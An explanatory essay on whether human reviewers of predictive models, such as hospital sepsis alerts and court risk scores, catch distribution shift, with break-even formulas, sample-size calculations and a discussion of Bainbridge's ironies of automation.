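# Does human review protect against distribution shift and new kinds of algorithmic failure?

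## What distribution shift is and what reviewers are expected to do about it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a predictive model and the data the model receives in use. Hospitals saw a large shift in early 2020, when COVID-19 became a common new cause of fever. Many hospitals used software that scans patient records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the daily share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.

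Hospitals, courts, banks and benefit offices that use such models often keep a person between the model's output and the decision. One common reason is the hope that this person will notice when the model stops working. Samuel Finlayson, Adarsh Subbaswamy and colleagues write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that clinicians are "generally responsible for identifying and reporting emerging problems" with the AI tools they use ("dataset shift" is another name for distribution shift). They then ask whether clinicians are prepared for that. In the sepsis case somebody did notice, and the University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. It is much less clear whether people catch such failures often enough to make review worthwhile.

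### The kinds of shift

An imaginary hospital uses a risk score for sepsis. Once an hour, the software reads each patient's temperature, heart rate, blood tests, age and diagnosis codes, and computes the probability that the patient will develop sepsis within a day. If the probability is above a threshold, the software alerts a nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor. Here x stands for the patient data and y for what happens to the patient. The developers fitted the score to old records, in which x and y occurred together with joint frequency P₁(x, y). Distribution shift means that the joint frequency on the ward today, P₂(x, y), differs from P₁(x, y). Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, sets out the usual types of shift, which are defined by which part of the joint frequency has changed.

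In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same (P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x), but P₁(y|x) = P₂(y|x)). Suppose the hospital buys a group of rural practices and its patients become older. There are more 80-year-olds, but an 80-year-old with given readings runs the same risk as before. If the score was accurate for old people, only the number of alerts changes. If the training data included few old people, the hospital now has many cases unlike those in the data, and errors that used to be rare become common. Such cases are called out-of-distribution, and cases like those in the training data are called in-distribution.

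Concept shift is a change in the relation between the inputs x and the outcome y, P₁(y|x) ≠ P₂(y|x). In 2019, a temperature of 39 °C with a fast pulse fairly often indicated a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 the same readings more often indicated a virus. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a less dramatic example in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, a newer, more sensitive blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A positive result on the old test almost always meant a heart attack, while the new test comes back positive in a variety of conditions.

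Real shifts tend to mix the two, as Groh points out, and the sepsis alerts of 2020 are an example. The letter in the *New England Journal* treats them as a case of a changed relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients in the beds, and that this alone could explain the higher share of patients with alerts. It would not explain why the total number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The difference matters to a reviewer because alerts about sicker patients may be correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, later found sepsis caused by the virus itself in 28% of COVID-positive admissions at five Massachusetts hospitals, so the extra alerts were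 probably not all false.

In a data error, the patients stay the same but their data reaches the model wrongly recorded, missing or miscalculated. In the imaginary hospital, a new batch of thermometers might send Fahrenheit readings to software that expects Celsius. Finlayson and colleagues cite a real model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital changed its data-management software, because the new program stored the same measurements in a slightly different form. They also cite the American switch to a new edition of the diagnosis codes, after which the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories jumped or fell by more than 20%, even though patients' health had not changed.

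A silent model change is an unannounced change to the model or to how it reaches its users. The vendor of the risk score might install a new version overnight, or lower the alert threshold. The nurse then faces the same problem as after a data shift, because past experience with the score no longer applies, even though the data have not shifted. In practice, the boundary between silent model changes and data errors is blurry. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* warns that routine updates to a records system can redefine a variable internally, which changes the model's inputs even though nobody has changed the model.

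The remaining kind is the adversarial input, which somebody has deliberately altered to make a model misread it, for instance by rewording a note or swapping a billing code to raise a patient's score. Groh counts these inputs as a special case of out-of-distribution data, citing a small sticker on a stop sign that fools an image classifier. Changed incentives can produce a similar pattern without anyone trying to fool a model. According to Finlayson and colleagues, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately when the American Medicare and Medicaid programmes introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories. Hospitals were responding to the payment rules, and the result was an ordinary distribution shift for any model that relied on those codes.

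### Why the model gives no warning

A predictive model is a formula that returns a number for any input in the right format. Suppose the risk score used only temperature and computed the log-odds of sepsis (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability) as degrees Celsius minus 40. A patient at 38 °C would get a risk of 12%, and a patient at 40 °C would get 50%. With the Fahrenheit thermometers, the patient at 38 °C is recorded as 100.4, so the log-odds are 60.4 and the screen shows a risk of 100%. The formula doesn't check whether a reading of 100.4 ever occurred in the training records, and the further a reading is outside the training range, the closer the predicted risk gets to 0% or 100%.

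Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of neural network behaves the same way. ReLU networks consist of units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function inside each. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The gaps between the network's raw scores for the different classes then grow in proportion to the factor. The network exponentiates these scores to convert them to probabilities, so the growing gaps push the top probability towards 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the network's weights. A rule that refers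 cases to a person when the model's confidence is low will therefore miss these inputs, because the model's confidence is highest there.

The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without bound. Pixel values and a patient's true temperature cannot, though a unit mix-up or typing error can make a recorded temperature far higher or lower than the true one. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a partial fix, showing that adding a specially constructed output class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data.

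Inputs that are new but not extreme are harder to detect. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the known labels fits, not whether any of them does. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane "dog" if the airplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats, and an ordinary but ambiguous animal may produce high uncertainty. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, scored an AUROC of 0.537. (AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Separating airplanes, cats and trucks doesn't require the features that tell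 a dog from a cat, so the network had not learned them. Larger models, more data and training on examples of "other" things did not remove the problem in their analysis. By the same reasoning, a score fitted to separate bacterial sepsis from its absence need not capture what distinguishes a new viral pneumonia.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an example of this with patients. Eniolade fitted five models for chronic kidney disease to 400 records from a hospital in India, where all five reached an AUROC of 1.00. On 97 patients from Boston, their AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. Eniolade also applied conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers that should contain the right one for 90% of patients. Two answers in the set would signal doubt. For the logistic regression model, the set held exactly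 one answer for every Boston patient, and that answer was right for about 24% of them, the same accuracy as declaring everyone ill. Another model returned an empty set for about half of the Boston patients, compared with about 3% of patients from the Indian hospital, which was a possible warning, but someone would have had to count the empty sets to notice it.

This is weak evidence on how often such collapses happen, because it comes from one author and a small sample. Seven of the 24 inputs were also missing in Boston, so he filled them with typical Indian values. But filling gaps with typical values is common, and it can make a model's confidence actively misleading. In *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026), a patient-forecasting model's uncertainty signal moved in the opposite direction to its error when missing measurements were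 replaced with averages.

### Three jobs for a reviewer

If the model's output carries no reliable warning, the warning has to come from somewhere else, and many rules assign that task to a person. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers seldom state what they want the human to do. They list nine possible roles, several of which (protecting dignity, taking the blame, preserving jobs) have little to do with accuracy. Two bear directly on failure. In the corrective role, the person improves individual results, and in the resilience role, the person acts as a backstop or an emergency stop. For distribution shift, it helps to split the resilience role in two, which gives three jobs in total.

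Case-level correction means a reviewer reverses a wrong recommendation in one case. A system-level alarm means someone recognises and reports that the model as a whole has stopped working properly. Fallback means people do the task themselves once the institution has switched the model off or stopped trusting it.

People can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. A nurse in the hospital with the faulty thermometers might touch a patient's forehead, find it cool, and correctly dismiss the alert. She does this forty times that week, but she assumes the problem is temporary and tells nobody, so the alerts continue on every other ward. Her colleague cannot tell the false alerts from the true ones and calls a doctor each time. He corrects no errors, but he raises the alarm by mentioning to the IT department that his shift had three times the usual number of alerts. The hospital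 then switches the score off, but the fallback fails because the younger nurses have never screened for sepsis without it.

The first nurse's silence is less negligent than it sounds, because one more false alert would hardly stand out. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports on a score that, at the chosen threshold, normally produced about six false alerts for every true one and caught 62% of sepsis cases.

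An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation, whether or not the decision is correct. A high override rate is not proof that reviewers are catching errors, since they may be discarding good advice. Checking this requires outcome labels, which are the correct answers, learned later, used to score both the prediction and the override. These labels arrive late and are incomplete. In the intensive-care records used in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a label exists only for patients whose clinicians ordered the relevant blood test within a set number of hours, so which predictions can be checked depends on what the clinicians suspected. Treatment can also make the labels misleading. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert may be recorded as a false alarm.

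Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. A nurse shows it when she follows a fever alert even though the patient's forehead feels cool. If nothing in the chart or the patient's condition suggests that the alert is wrong, following it is still an error, but it isn't automation bias, and different training would not help her avoid it. The standard medical example comes from mammography. Finlayson and colleagues note that software for marking suspicious spots seemed to help radiologists in preliminary studies, but some later analyses found that they performed worse with it.

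European law now covers most of this in the human-oversight article of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended to July 2026. Providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to disregard, override or reverse an output, which corresponds to case-level correction. Overseers must also be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which they need to do to raise an alarm, to remain aware of automation bias, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article does not list fallback among these abilities. A stop button brings the software to a safe state, but the article does not require that anyone on the ward can still do the work.

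### What different kinds of evidence can show

Formal arguments can show when a reviewer is worth having, such as how rare and how harmful the failures must be, but they cannot establish that a particular hospital meets those conditions. Laboratory experiments can get closer, because an experimenter who makes the advice deteriorate halfway through knows the right answer to every case and can compare people with and without the advice. These experiments measure correction well but alarms poorly, since a participant alone at a screen usually has no colleagues to consult and nobody to report to. Experiments with doctors, drivers and plant operators involve real expertise, and some test fallback directly by shutting off the automation and timing the takeover. However, failures happen far more often in these experiments than in working life, and people who expect failures look for them. Tests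 with doctored images measure only whether a person can perceive the alteration.

Records of deployed tools show what reviewers did outside experiments, including how long a fault lasted before someone reported it. These records have no control group, and they are biased because they omit failures that nobody noticed. The pandemic partly makes up for this bias because it hit many institutions at once, and researchers could later examine models whether or not anyone had complained. But everyone knew about the pandemic from the news, so reviewers' success then is little evidence that they would catch an unannounced change, such as a new variable definition. Language models that providers altered without notice are closer to that case.

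The last question is how reviewers compare with drift monitors, which are programs that test incoming data, outputs or errors for change and raise an alert. The comparison matters even where reviewers perform well, because a nurse's alarm is much less useful if software would have raised the same one a week earlier.

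## The argument that human review earns its cost in rare cases

The case against keeping a reviewer rests mostly on average accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. On tasks where the AI was stronger, the teams did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, but where the human was stronger, they did 0.46 better than the human alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) looked only at generative AI and found a loss of 0.35, although AI agents collected the data and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

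In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the position a reviewer is in. Defenders of review can accept the finding and still want a reviewer, because of an argument with five premises:

1. Models fail in conditions that their developers did not foresee.
2. Accuracy studies miss these failures, because they test models on data like the training data.
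3. People have information or common sense that the model lacks.
4. Reviewers notice the failure and act on it.
5. The losses they avert exceed what review costs on ordinary cases.

### Where the premises come from

Crootof and colleagues argue that algorithms are brittle. Training data contain few uncommon situations, so a model has the least to learn from in the strangest cases. Their further claim that even the most advanced systems "quickly fail with even minor variations in the task or context" is too strong as a general rule, since a sepsis score that is accurate for old people will stay accurate when more of them are admitted. But the argument requires only that some models sometimes fail badly, as the intensive-care model did when it lost accuracy after a change of software.

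The complaint about accuracy studies comes from *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021). Researchers usually split a dataset at random, train the model on one part and use the rest to test both the model and its human partners. The test cases therefore resemble the training cases, which Liu and colleagues call a "best-case scenario for AI". The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues can't settle how much this matters, because they recorded the type of task, data and AI in each experiment but not whether the test cases differed from the training cases. Some of the experiments also measured accuracy on as few as 15 images, and a failure that affects one case in a hundred has only a 14% chance of appearing in a sample that small.

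None of this shows that people would do better in the missing cases. Liu and colleagues expected them to, but in their experiments the human-AI teams did at most slightly better than the AI alone.

The standard example of information that a model lacks is the "broken leg" of Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, from his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. An equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the equation. Meehl did not mean this as a general licence to override formulas. In a 1996 preface, which Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes, he reported that at most 5% of 136 studies favoured the expert over the formula. The example works because a broken leg, unlike a hunch that the professor looks tired, is easy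 to verify and all but rules out the trip. Crootof and colleagues similarly warn that every case is unusual in some way, and that if reviewers adjust recommendations by default, the institution loses the consistency it wanted from the algorithm.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, express the broken-leg case as a condition on probabilities. There must be some chance, however small, that the doctor recognises a disease the algorithm misses, and some chance that only the doctor correctly judges the disease to be absent. It follows from their definitions that review changes accuracy by the share of cases in which the final decision corrects the algorithm, minus the share in which it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A doctor who recognises some real exceptions can therefore still lower accuracy by seeing too many where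 there are none.

Crootof and colleagues imagine a doctor who knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse the blood transfusion that a risk calculator assumes. They also imagine a driver who has never seen a kangaroo before but steers around one at night. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff hear the caller but the risk score uses only administrative records.

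The kangaroo example is different from the rest because a car's cameras can detect the animal as well as the driver can. The driver's advantage is common sense, which is what an unforeseen shift requires. The broken leg, the patient's faith and the phone call are facts the model doesn't receive, and reviewers have such facts on ordinary days too. This is a good reason to expect hotline workers to do better than laboratory participants who see the same text or picture as the AI, but a weaker reason to expect special help in rare conditions, when the reviewer's own experience may also be out of date. In March 2020, for example, few doctors had treated many COVID-19 patients.

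Reviewers may also fail to use the information they have, though De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline workers did override wrong scores in many cases. They also describe two opposite kinds of failure. Automation bias includes overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion means ignoring a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than the person using it. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have studied automation bias mainly in diagnostic tasks that have a correct answer, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, and algorithm aversion mainly in forecasts of human behaviour, where every forecaster makes mistakes. If that pattern holds outside the studies, reviewers in hospitals will tend to miss failures and reviewers in courts will tend to reject good advice.

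The last premise, that the averted losses are large enough, gets some support from the other side of the debate. Vaccaro and colleagues write that it may be worth including people in radiology or bail decisions, even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided they reduce the number of "rare but very undesirable errors". They suggest a measure that weights each kind of error by its expected cost, and such a measure is easy to write down for distribution shift.

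### When review breaks even

Suppose that review costs c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary cases. A shift adds u points of error, and reviewers reverse a share d of the added errors. An error during a shift costs k times as much as an ordinary one. If s is the share of all cases that fall within a shift, then review loses (1 − s)·c on the ordinary cases and gains s·k·d·u on the shifted ones. The gain is larger than the loss when

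s > c / (c + k·d·u).

The table gives this break-even share for c = 2 and u = 40. All of the numbers are illustrative.

| Share of added errors reversed (d) | Shifted errors cost the same (k = 1) | Shifted errors cost ten times as much (k = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | 83% | 33% |

If a shift affects every case while it lasts, these shares can be read as fractions of a year. With k = 1, reviewers who reverse half of the added errors earn their cost if the model is broken for at least 33 days a year. For reviewers who reverse a tenth of them, the model must be broken for at least four months a year, or about 17 days if shifted errors cost ten times as much.

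If a pandemic breaks a model for six months every ten years, s is 5%. With k = 1, reviewers would then have to reverse 95% of the added errors to make up for the harm they do in the other nine and a half years. With k = 10, they would have to reverse only about 10%. If only 1% of cases are shifted and k = 1, even perfect reviewers do more harm than good, because they gain 0.4 points on average and lose almost 2. Rarity by itself therefore counts against review, and the argument for review needs the rare failures to be unusually harmful.

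Errors during a distribution shift aren't obviously more harmful than ordinary errors. A missed case of sepsis is as bad for the patient in an ordinary year as in a pandemic. If review causes some missed cases on ordinary days, those count fully against it. Errors during a shift do more harm only if they are of a worse kind, or if they come all at once and the institution can't cope, for instance because false alerts on every ward take up all the doctors' time.

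The accuracy lost to human review on ordinary cases, c, varies a lot between tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, so c was 4 percentage points. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Human review was therefore 17 points more accurate than the AI alone, and would have been worthwhile even without distribution shift.

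The average c may also no longer be positive. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI systems, notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss among its experiments from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis*, which draws on newer and almost entirely different experiments, so setting c to zero would be unwise. Halving or quartering it is more defensible. With c = 0.5, k = 1 and d = 0.1, the break-even share falls from 33% to 11%. However, c should also include wages and delays, which accuracy studies leave out.

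### The disputed quantity

An institution can measure c in an ordinary month, estimate u once outcome labels arrive, and set k according to its own view of the harm. It cannot learn d until the model fails while reviewers are checking its output, and the next failure may look quite different from the last one. Most of the disagreement about human review in rare cases is about d. In the table, with k = 1, lowering d from 0.5 to 0.01 raises the break-even share from 9% to 83%.

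The 2024 meta-analysis offers some grounds for optimism, because teams gained when the person was better than the AI, and a bad enough shift makes the AI worse than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the algorithm. On this view, a reviewer who is normally a burden becomes useful when the model breaks.

But the people in those experiments had the advantage throughout. A reviewer who meets an unannounced shift has often worked for years with a model that was usually right, and so has had good reason to learn to defer to it. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which an algorithm's strong advantage erodes people's corrections. They also found that people and algorithms together can outperform either alone despite automation bias, as long as the two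 tend to make different errors. If the trap is common, d is lowest for the best models, which institutions are also most likely to rely on. However, a large failure is easier to see than a small one, so d probably rises with u, and it would be a mistake to vary the two independently.

MIDAS, a program that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of benefit fraud, provides some evidence of how well reviewers can catch errors. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of its fully automated accusations to be wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. If the two groups of cases were alike, and if reviewers never dismissed a real fraud, then reviewers must have reversed about 94% of the wrong accusations, which would be an excellent d. (Of 100 accusations, 93 would be wrong and 7 right, and the error rate would fall to 44% if only about 5.5 of the wrong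 ones remained.) But the two groups may have differed from the start, and a program that is nearly always wrong gives reviewers far more practice at catching its errors than a good model that fails once in ten years.

### The value of an alarm

The formula counts only corrections to individual cases. It omits the system-level alarm and the fallback that follows, which together can be worth much more than those corrections.

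Suppose a shift lasts 100 days, and reviewers raise an alarm that gets the model switched off after ten. During those ten days, reviewers reverse a tenth of the added errors. For the remaining 90 days, the fallback of people working alone removes only half of them, because people also make errors. Over the whole shift, the share of added errors removed is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.46. With c = 2, u = 40 and k = 1, the break-even share drops from 33% to 10%. If reviewers raise the alarm in only one shift out of five, the break-even share is 23%, still below 33%. These numbers are also illustrative.

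An alarm also needs only one person to raise it. A nurse who corrects a recommendation protects only their own patients, whereas the Michigan nurses who complained about sepsis alerts got them paused for everyone. This makes the alarm the most promising part of the defence, but it is a poor argument for letting reviewers override individual recommendations, because a hospital could show nurses the scores and ask them to report anything odd without letting them change the recommendations. That would avoid the part of c that comes from bad overrides, but false alarms would still switch off a model that works.

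### Bainbridge's objection

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) raised a famous objection to relying on human monitors, such as the people in process plants and on flight decks who watch an automatic system and take over when something goes wrong. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

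Bainbridge gives two reasons why this fails, one of which is limited attention. She cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concludes that people cannot monitor for unlikely abnormalities, so an automatic alarm has to do it, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. She adds that making operators keep a log does not solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

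Her other reason is that a computer takes more factors into account, and more quickly, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging them, and Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task".

Bainbridge also warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is out of hand, which is why she says that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Predictive models often fail without obvious signs, as the sepsis score did with the faulty thermometers. She adds that taking over is hardest in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than usual from someone who may be out of practice. She rules out human rescue for failures that unfold within seconds. If no reliable automatic response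 exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she writes, nobody should build the process.

The objection about attention applies much more strongly to someone who watches a screen than to someone who handles every case. Bainbridge herself says that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for their own task, though they may be poor at noticing changes in others. A hotline worker who listens to each caller is in a similar position, but a d close to zero seems realistic for a clerk who approves a list of scores at the end of the day.

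Her argument about judgement applies to decisions that designers can specify fully, so that the computer has everything it needs. It doesn't cover the broken leg case, because someone who knows about the leg can reject the prediction about the professor without being able to redo the calculation. The argument is stronger when the reviewer and the model look at the same data, as when a radiologist checks software that reads scans.

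Bainbridge thought that the more advanced a system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be, since designers leave to operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of her paper, is more positive about the people in such systems and calls human variability "an indispensable asset". Strauch, in a later paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, considers the problems Bainbridge raised still unresolved. Defenders of human review can fairly cite Bainbridge for the claim that automated systems need people, but she was pessimistic about whether people can do what these systems need from them unless institutions invest heavily in training.

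### When people make the failure worse

Crootof and colleagues list resilience among the legitimate reasons for keeping a person in the loop, but they distrust how policymakers reach that conclusion. Since 1951, engineers have drawn up "MABA-MABA" lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". One list includes "reacting to unexpected low-probability events" among people's strengths, which is the ability that this defence of human review relies on. Crootof and colleagues warn against assuming that combining a person and a machine yields the strengths of both. The two form a new system, which can fail in ways that neither would alone.

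They cite the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. An instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water still covered the reactor core. Misled by this, the staff took actions that uncovered the core, and without those actions the meltdown would not have happened. When data are wrong in this way, the person works from the same bad data as the machine, and d can be negative.

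The 2017 collision of the American destroyer *USS John McCain* is more troubling for the case for human review, because the captain noticed a problem and acted on it. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so he ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors transfer control of the steering without realising it. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died.

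Crootof and colleagues blame the design of these systems more than the people in them. They want regulators to oversee the person and the machine as one system, and don't conclude that people should be removed from it. Accidents are also a skewed sample, since there is no inquiry when a captain switches to manual mode and avoids a collision. The two cases show that human intervention can make a rare failure worse, but not how often it does.

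## What a reviewer can see in one case and what shows only in many

The break-even formula uses a single number for d, the share of added errors that reviewers reverse, but d depends a lot on whether the evidence of a failure appears in one case or only across many. Some wrong recommendations contradict a fact that the reviewer can look up. Others look just like the mistakes the model has always made, and the only sign of trouble is that there are more of them.

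### Errors that a single case exposes

A court might use a risk score to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. If a software fault sets everyone's number of earlier arrests to zero, a man with eleven arrests gets a low score. A judge who has his file can spot the error without statistics or knowing what he does next, because the file contradicts the recorded zero. One such case is enough for a correction, and two or three are enough to suspect the software.

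This works only if the reviewer has a second source for the fact and consults it. Hotline workers in Allegheny County apparently did, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they were more likely to override badly miscalculated scores. A judge whose screen shows only the final score cannot see the zero, though she may still find the score oddly low. If the same fault also emptied the file, the two sources match and comparing them won't reveal the error.

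Data errors are the failures most likely to leave a contradiction of this kind, while concept shift often leaves none. When a hospital switches to the more sensitive troponin test, a doctor may see a positive result in a patient who turns out not to have had a heart attack. The doctor can learn very little from this one case, because the old test occasionally produced such results too, and the new one only produces them more often.

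### How many cases it takes to notice a higher error rate

Suppose a model is normally wrong in 5% of cases and a shift doubles this to 10%. A simple statistical test counts the errors among n cases with known outcomes and signals a change if the count is too high. The sample must be large enough for the test to give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test) and to detect a doubled error rate 80% of the time (80% power).

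The share of errors in a sample of n cases varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the variation roughly follows a normal curve, 5% of samples lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the true rate, and 80% lie above a point 0.842 standard deviations below it. The threshold for an alarm must therefore be 1.645 standard deviations above 5% and 0.842 standard deviations below 10%. Together, these two distances have to fill the gap between the rates:

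1.645·√(0.05·0.95/n) + 0.842·√(0.10·0.90/n) = 0.10 − 0.05

Solving for n gives

n = ((1.645·0.218 + 0.842·0.300) / 0.05)² ≈ 150.

Among 150 cases, one expects 7.5 errors at the old rate and 15 at the new one, and the threshold is about 12. (An exact calculation requires slightly more cases.)

A reviewer who handles 20 cases a week and learns the outcome of a quarter of them collects five outcomes a week, so 150 outcomes take 30 weeks. Before that, the evidence is very weak. In four weeks, the reviewer would see one error on average at the old rate and two at the new one, but even at the old rate, 26% of four-week periods contain two or more errors.

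Forty such reviewers who pool their results collect 200 outcomes a week and need less than one week to detect the rise in errors. Yet 59% of them would see no errors in the first week of the shift. An office that collects outcomes can therefore notice a moderate rise in errors that an individual reviewer would mostly miss.

A large failure can show up in just a few cases. The table in the previous section assumed a shift that adds 40 percentage points of error, which here means a rise from 5% to 45%. The normal curve approximates such small samples poorly, so the figures below are exact binomial probabilities. With six known outcomes and an alarm at two or more errors, the false-alarm rate is 3.3% and the chance of detecting the shift is 84%. With five outcomes, the chance of detection falls to 74%. A single reviewer would collect six outcomes in just over a week. This supports the earlier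 guess that d rises with the size of the failure.

These numbers rest on several assumptions:

- The cases are independent of each other.
- The shift arrives all at once and stays.
- The cases with known outcomes are a random sample.
- The reviewer knows that the old error rate was exactly 5%.
- The reviewer runs the test once, at a time chosen in advance.

The last two are generous to the reviewer. A reviewer who has to learn the old rate from experience needs about 340 outcomes from before the shift and 340 from after it, or 68 weeks of each. One who checks every Friday whether the model has got worse will eventually raise a false alarm, which sequential tests in software are designed to handle. Even an attentive person is less reliable than an ideal statistical test, and few reviewers keep a tally. For a reviewer who has only outcomes to go on, 150 cases is therefore closer to a minimum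 than an estimate.

Reviewers can sometimes notice a change sooner from how often the model raises an alert, because they don't have to wait for outcomes. By the same formula, 46 patients would have been enough to detect the rise in sepsis alerts that Wong and colleagues measured, from 9% to 21% of patients, if it had happened overnight. So it makes sense that nurses could complain about the alerts within weeks. But a higher alert rate shows only that something has changed, not that the model has got worse.

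### Outcomes that arrive late or never

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a 2026 study of a mammography tool, shows how long outcomes can take. It includes 18 screening examinations that missed a cancer, which doctors diagnosed 98 to 328 days later, with a median of 239 days. If every outcome took the median time, the single reviewer from the example would need 64 weeks to notice the doubled error rate instead of 30. The forty reviewers would need about 35 weeks instead of less than one, because pooling lets them collect outcomes faster but doesn't shorten the wait for each one.

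Nine of the 18 cancers were found only because the women were at high risk and had additional MRI scans. In women without such scans, the same errors might have gone unnoticed for longer. The errors an institution learns about therefore depend on which patients it follows up.

Often the decision itself determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never finds out how the applicant would have done. Similarly, when a child-welfare hotline screens out a call, it may not learn that the child was in danger unless somebody calls again.

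Because these labels are selective, a shift may go undetected however many outcomes are known. Suppose a shift makes the hotline's model underrate danger, and staff follow its advice. The new errors are then concentrated among the calls that nobody investigates, so the error rate among investigated calls may not rise at all. Overrides help a little, because a bank clerk who grants a loan against the model's advice finds out whether the customer repays it. Reviewers who have learned to defer to the model override it less often, so they see less of the evidence that could correct their automation bias.

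When people can't see outcomes, they seem to judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin asked 301 online participants to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For the first 20 predictions, the researchers chose cases where people tend to feel confident. The model matched the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but it was right 70% of the time in every group. For the last ten predictions, the model gave everyone the same advice. Participants who had seen more agreement followed that advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and thought the model was more accurate.

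This habit can give some warning of distribution shift. If a model's outputs suddenly start to contradict an experienced nurse's judgment in cases that seem obvious to her, she has reason to suspect the model before any outcomes are known. The habit fails when her experience is as outdated as the training data, because she and the model then make the same mistakes and she keeps trusting it. It may also lead her to distrust an update that improved the model.

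In a second experiment with 466 participants, Lu and Yin told people how accurate the model had been so far. People then relied on that number, and their agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect. Relying on the number is sensible if it is current, but an accuracy figure from before a shift could presumably keep reviewers trusting a broken model.

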